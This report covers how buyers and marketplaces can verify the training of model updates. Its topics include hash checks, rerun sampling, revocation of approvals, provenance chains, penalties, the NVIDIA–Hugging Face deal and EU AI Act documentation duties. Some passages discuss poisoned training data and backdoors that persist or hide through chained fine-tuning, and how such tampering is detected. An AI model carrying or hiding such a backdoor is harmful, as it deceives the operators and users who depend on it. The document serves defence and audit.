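Someone who downloads a model to try at home can't demand a training record. They can download a specific version, compare its hash with the one the supplier published, and choose a format that can't run code when it loads. They should also refuse custom loading code and read the chat template. If they run the model without access to the network or private files, a hidden fault can do little damage. These steps take a few minutes, but they tell the user almost nothing about how the supplier trained the model.

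A company that orders a customer-service model, as in our example, can put its demands in the contract. The most likely fault is that the supplier cuts the training short to save money, which ten random reruns would almost certainly expose. A 10% sample is also enough to detect moderate tampering. The company should have someone other than the supplier evaluate the final file, and it should keep the previous version ready. It can limit the damage from anything the checks miss by requiring approval before the model issues refunds or opens customer accounts.

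For a medical or government system, the company or agency must consider an attacker who changes one step or poisons a few hundred examples. A 10% sample is too small for that, so an auditor should rerun every step, inside the hospital or agency if necessary to keep confidential records there. Specialists should also review the data and write tests based on the data. The operator could then start with a small group of users and require a person to approve important decisions. If the supplier can't provide a complete training record, the safest choice is to reject the update and keep the old version.

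### Responding to a failed check

If a rerun doesn't match the record and a second machine confirms the mismatch, the two sides can use binary search to find the step where they disagree. Meanwhile, the old version stays in service and the marketplace holds the payment.

The remedy depends on the fault. If the template was unapproved, it has to be corrected and the model evaluated again. If someone altered step 1,000, the supplier can return to the model's state after step 999 and repeat the remaining 2,126 steps, then the safety training. If the supplier trained on forbidden data throughout, it has to start again, and the customer may prefer to find another supplier.

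When the fault is found after release, the operator usually wants to return to the previous version, which is harder than restoring one file. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and that prompts, document indexes and output filters also depend on particular versions. They propose a file that lists the whole combination, like the lockfiles programmers use to record the exact versions of software packages. For our order, the lockfile would contain the hashes of the base model, adapter, tokenizer, template and prompts, and the version of the serving program.

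Customers of a hosted model can restore their own prompts but not the provider's old weights. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts that give the customer a say over versions and tie the service to a cryptographic record of the model. Such a contract could, for example, require the provider to keep each version available for six months after replacing it.

They also suggest tagging every answer with the versions that produced it, so that after an incident the operator could find the customers who received answers from the faulty version. The tag should contain a hash of the weights actually loaded into memory. If it only repeated the model name from a settings file, the tags on the answers from the modified DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect would have looked normal.

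The marketplace must also withdraw its approval by publishing a signed statement that the approval no longer holds, because it can't erase signatures that others have copied or entries in a public log. Every gate must check for such statements before it accepts a file. An attacker might try to keep a gate from receiving them, so the marketplace should regularly publish, for instance every day, a complete list of withdrawals with an expiry time. A gate without a current list should hold new files.

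How many approvals the marketplace withdraws depends on what went wrong. If one training record is found to be false, the marketplace can withdraw that model's approval and mark the models built on it for review. If an intruder stole the supplier's signing key, every record signed with it since the theft is in doubt. The dates in a public log help separate those records from earlier ones if somebody can establish when the theft happened.

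To be something users can act on, a notice should give the hashes of the affected files, the claim that failed, the dates when the files were available, and the version to use instead. Gates can read the hashes automatically and block the files. The list of hashes should also prevent anyone from rolling back to an older version that the marketplace has already withdrawn.

### Chained updates

Suppliers often build one update on another. If h(k) is the hash of version k's weights, the record for update k must show that

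h(k−1) → h(k)

is the result of permitted training. The whole chain holds only if every record is sound and each update starts from the hash with which the previous one ended. A marketplace that has already approved version 4 needs to check only the new link to approve version 5.

Suppose update 2 turns out to have been trained on poisoned data outside the registered set. The records for updates 3, 4 and 5 are still correct, because their suppliers followed the agreed steps. But those suppliers started from weights that should not have been approved, so all three versions are now in doubt.

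Doubt about update 2 does not mean that the versions built on it are all harmful. Further training may have weakened a backdoor, but it may also have made it harder to find. Tests of version 5 can reveal a problem, but they can't show that every update followed the agreed policy. Establishing that requires somebody to repeat update 2 with the right data and then redo updates 3 to 5 on top of it, which is possible if the suppliers kept their data and settings. The suppliers can't attach the old adapters to the repaired version, because they trained those adapters for different weights.

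Small risks also add up over a chain of updates. If each update independently has a 5% chance of introducing an undetected fault, there is a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance that ten updates in a row introduce none. For important systems, it may be worth occasionally retraining a well-checked base model in a single run on all the approved data.

Finding the affected models is often the hardest part. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 identified instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could do this automatically, because no software connected the dataset with the models derived from it.

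A marketplace can record which models and datasets each accepted model or dataset was built from. If one turns out to be faulty, a program can use these records to find and notify everyone who built on it, directly or indirectly. If each model has three direct descendants, a fault in one model affects 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 others after three generations.

Merged models have several parents, and a model trained on another's answers has a parent whose weights it doesn't contain. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can represent only steps with a single parent. That seems to understate in-toto, whose records can list several input files. The bigger obstacle is probably that companies keep their records separately, or keep none. Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the others have no base model, but a metadata search would miss any descendants whose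 makers left the field blank. Comparing weights could identify many of these, but not models whose only link to a parent is training on its answers.

### Who pays for the evidence

The supplier bears most of the cost of proving how an update was trained or making the training repeatable, while users get the benefit. A customer who places a custom order can pay a higher price for this evidence. A marketplace with thousands of buyers can have one auditor rerun the training once and divide the fee among the buyers. The marketplace should choose the auditor, because suppliers tend to prefer lenient ones. When a free model has many small users, each is better off waiting for someone else to pay for the evidence.

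Penalties can make honesty cheaper than cheating. Suppose a supplier saves an amount s if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses d if the marketplace catches it. With a detection probability of P, cheating pays on average if

(1 − P) · s > P · d

Ten reruns have a more than 99.9% chance of catching a supplier that runs only half the steps, so the threat of losing the payment is enough to deter it. If the chance were only 10%, d would have to be more than nine times s, and the marketplace might ask for a deposit. A deposit does little against sabotage, because the intruder doesn't pay it.

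Suppliers also have reasons not to disclose where a model comes from. Cesarano and Monperrus mention restrictive licences, trade secrets and the risk that disclosure will lead to legal claims. They suggest records that reveal only the property being checked, backed by contracts or regulation.

A zero-knowledge proof can protect licensed data and trade secrets, but it doesn't remove the legal risk of registering a dataset, which creates evidence. A supplier that trained on copied books may prefer to have no record of them, not even a secret commitment, because a court could later order it to open the commitment. The marketplace therefore has to make the record a condition of sale, or list models without one less prominently.

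### The hub's own interests

A hub earns more by hosting many models than by screening them strictly, and it decides how to apply its own rules. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company removed a model advertised for "offensive cyber" but still hosted others that their makers advertised for cyberattacks. The company did not answer his questions about why it treated them differently. Suppliers and users would need published criteria and a public reason for every decision if a hub also judged training records.

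The hub's owner may also offer its own models. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. NVIDIA says it is the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. It promises that the platform will stay open to all model makers and that developers won't have to use NVIDIA's computing products.

The sale has not gone through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether NVIDIA could use the hub to harm competitors.

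The purchase could give NVIDIA several roles in verification. It would own the hub that approves models, supply many of those models, and certify the keys its GPUs use to sign attestations. The hub could also favour NVIDIA's hardware unintentionally, because much of the software for exact reruns works only on NVIDIA GPUs. If the hub gave a "verified" label to rerun models, it would often have to refuse the label to suppliers who trained on other chips. The promise of openness covers building and deploying models, but not how the hub would check them.

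There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to misuse such a position. A simple safeguard would be to have an outside auditor check the owner's models and to record all decisions in a public log. The hub could also accept evidence from any hardware that reproduces the recorded results.

### What the law asks in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products. This documentation must cover the models' intended tasks, their technical details, and the type, origin and preparation of the training data. Providers must also keep more detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been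 able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may not have to supply the documentation. The exemption requires public weights and free use, and it doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks. Exempt providers must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy.

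A company that modifies someone else's model usually has none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. It then has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

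Our order is nowhere near the threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the base model's developer trained its 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, that took

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations

and a third of this is 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 200,000 examples of 2,048 tokens takes at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, so the update would have to be roughly 12,000 times larger to count. If the modifier can't estimate the original computation, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model without systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 1,900 times the size of our order.

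Large updates can exceed the limit. Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2. If so, the modification used about three times as much compute as the original training.

Different rules apply when a developer updates its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The provider has to keep its existing documentation up to date, however small the update.

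The customer in our example may therefore have no right to documentation under these provisions. The supplier's update is too small to make it a model provider, and the developer of an open base model may be exempt. Using the model in a medical or other sensitive system may give the customer further duties, but it doesn't turn a supplier below the threshold into a model provider.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, including the model's producer, its hash, its limitations and the models it came from. The list also includes a digital signature by the bill's author, who need not be the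 company that trained the model.

A signed software bill of materials may still be wrong, and its author may enter "unknown" if the producer gives no version number. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7 list is voluntary, although it may help companies meet duties under the AI Act. In July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) recommended that organisations produce and request these bills for all software, including AI.

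The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and this guidance both rely on the supplier's own account of training. In the EU, the threat of a fine gives providers a reason to make that account accurate. Neither the Act's duties nor the guidance requires a rerun, a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of training. A customer who wants stronger evidence has to ask for it in the contract, before the supplier starts training.
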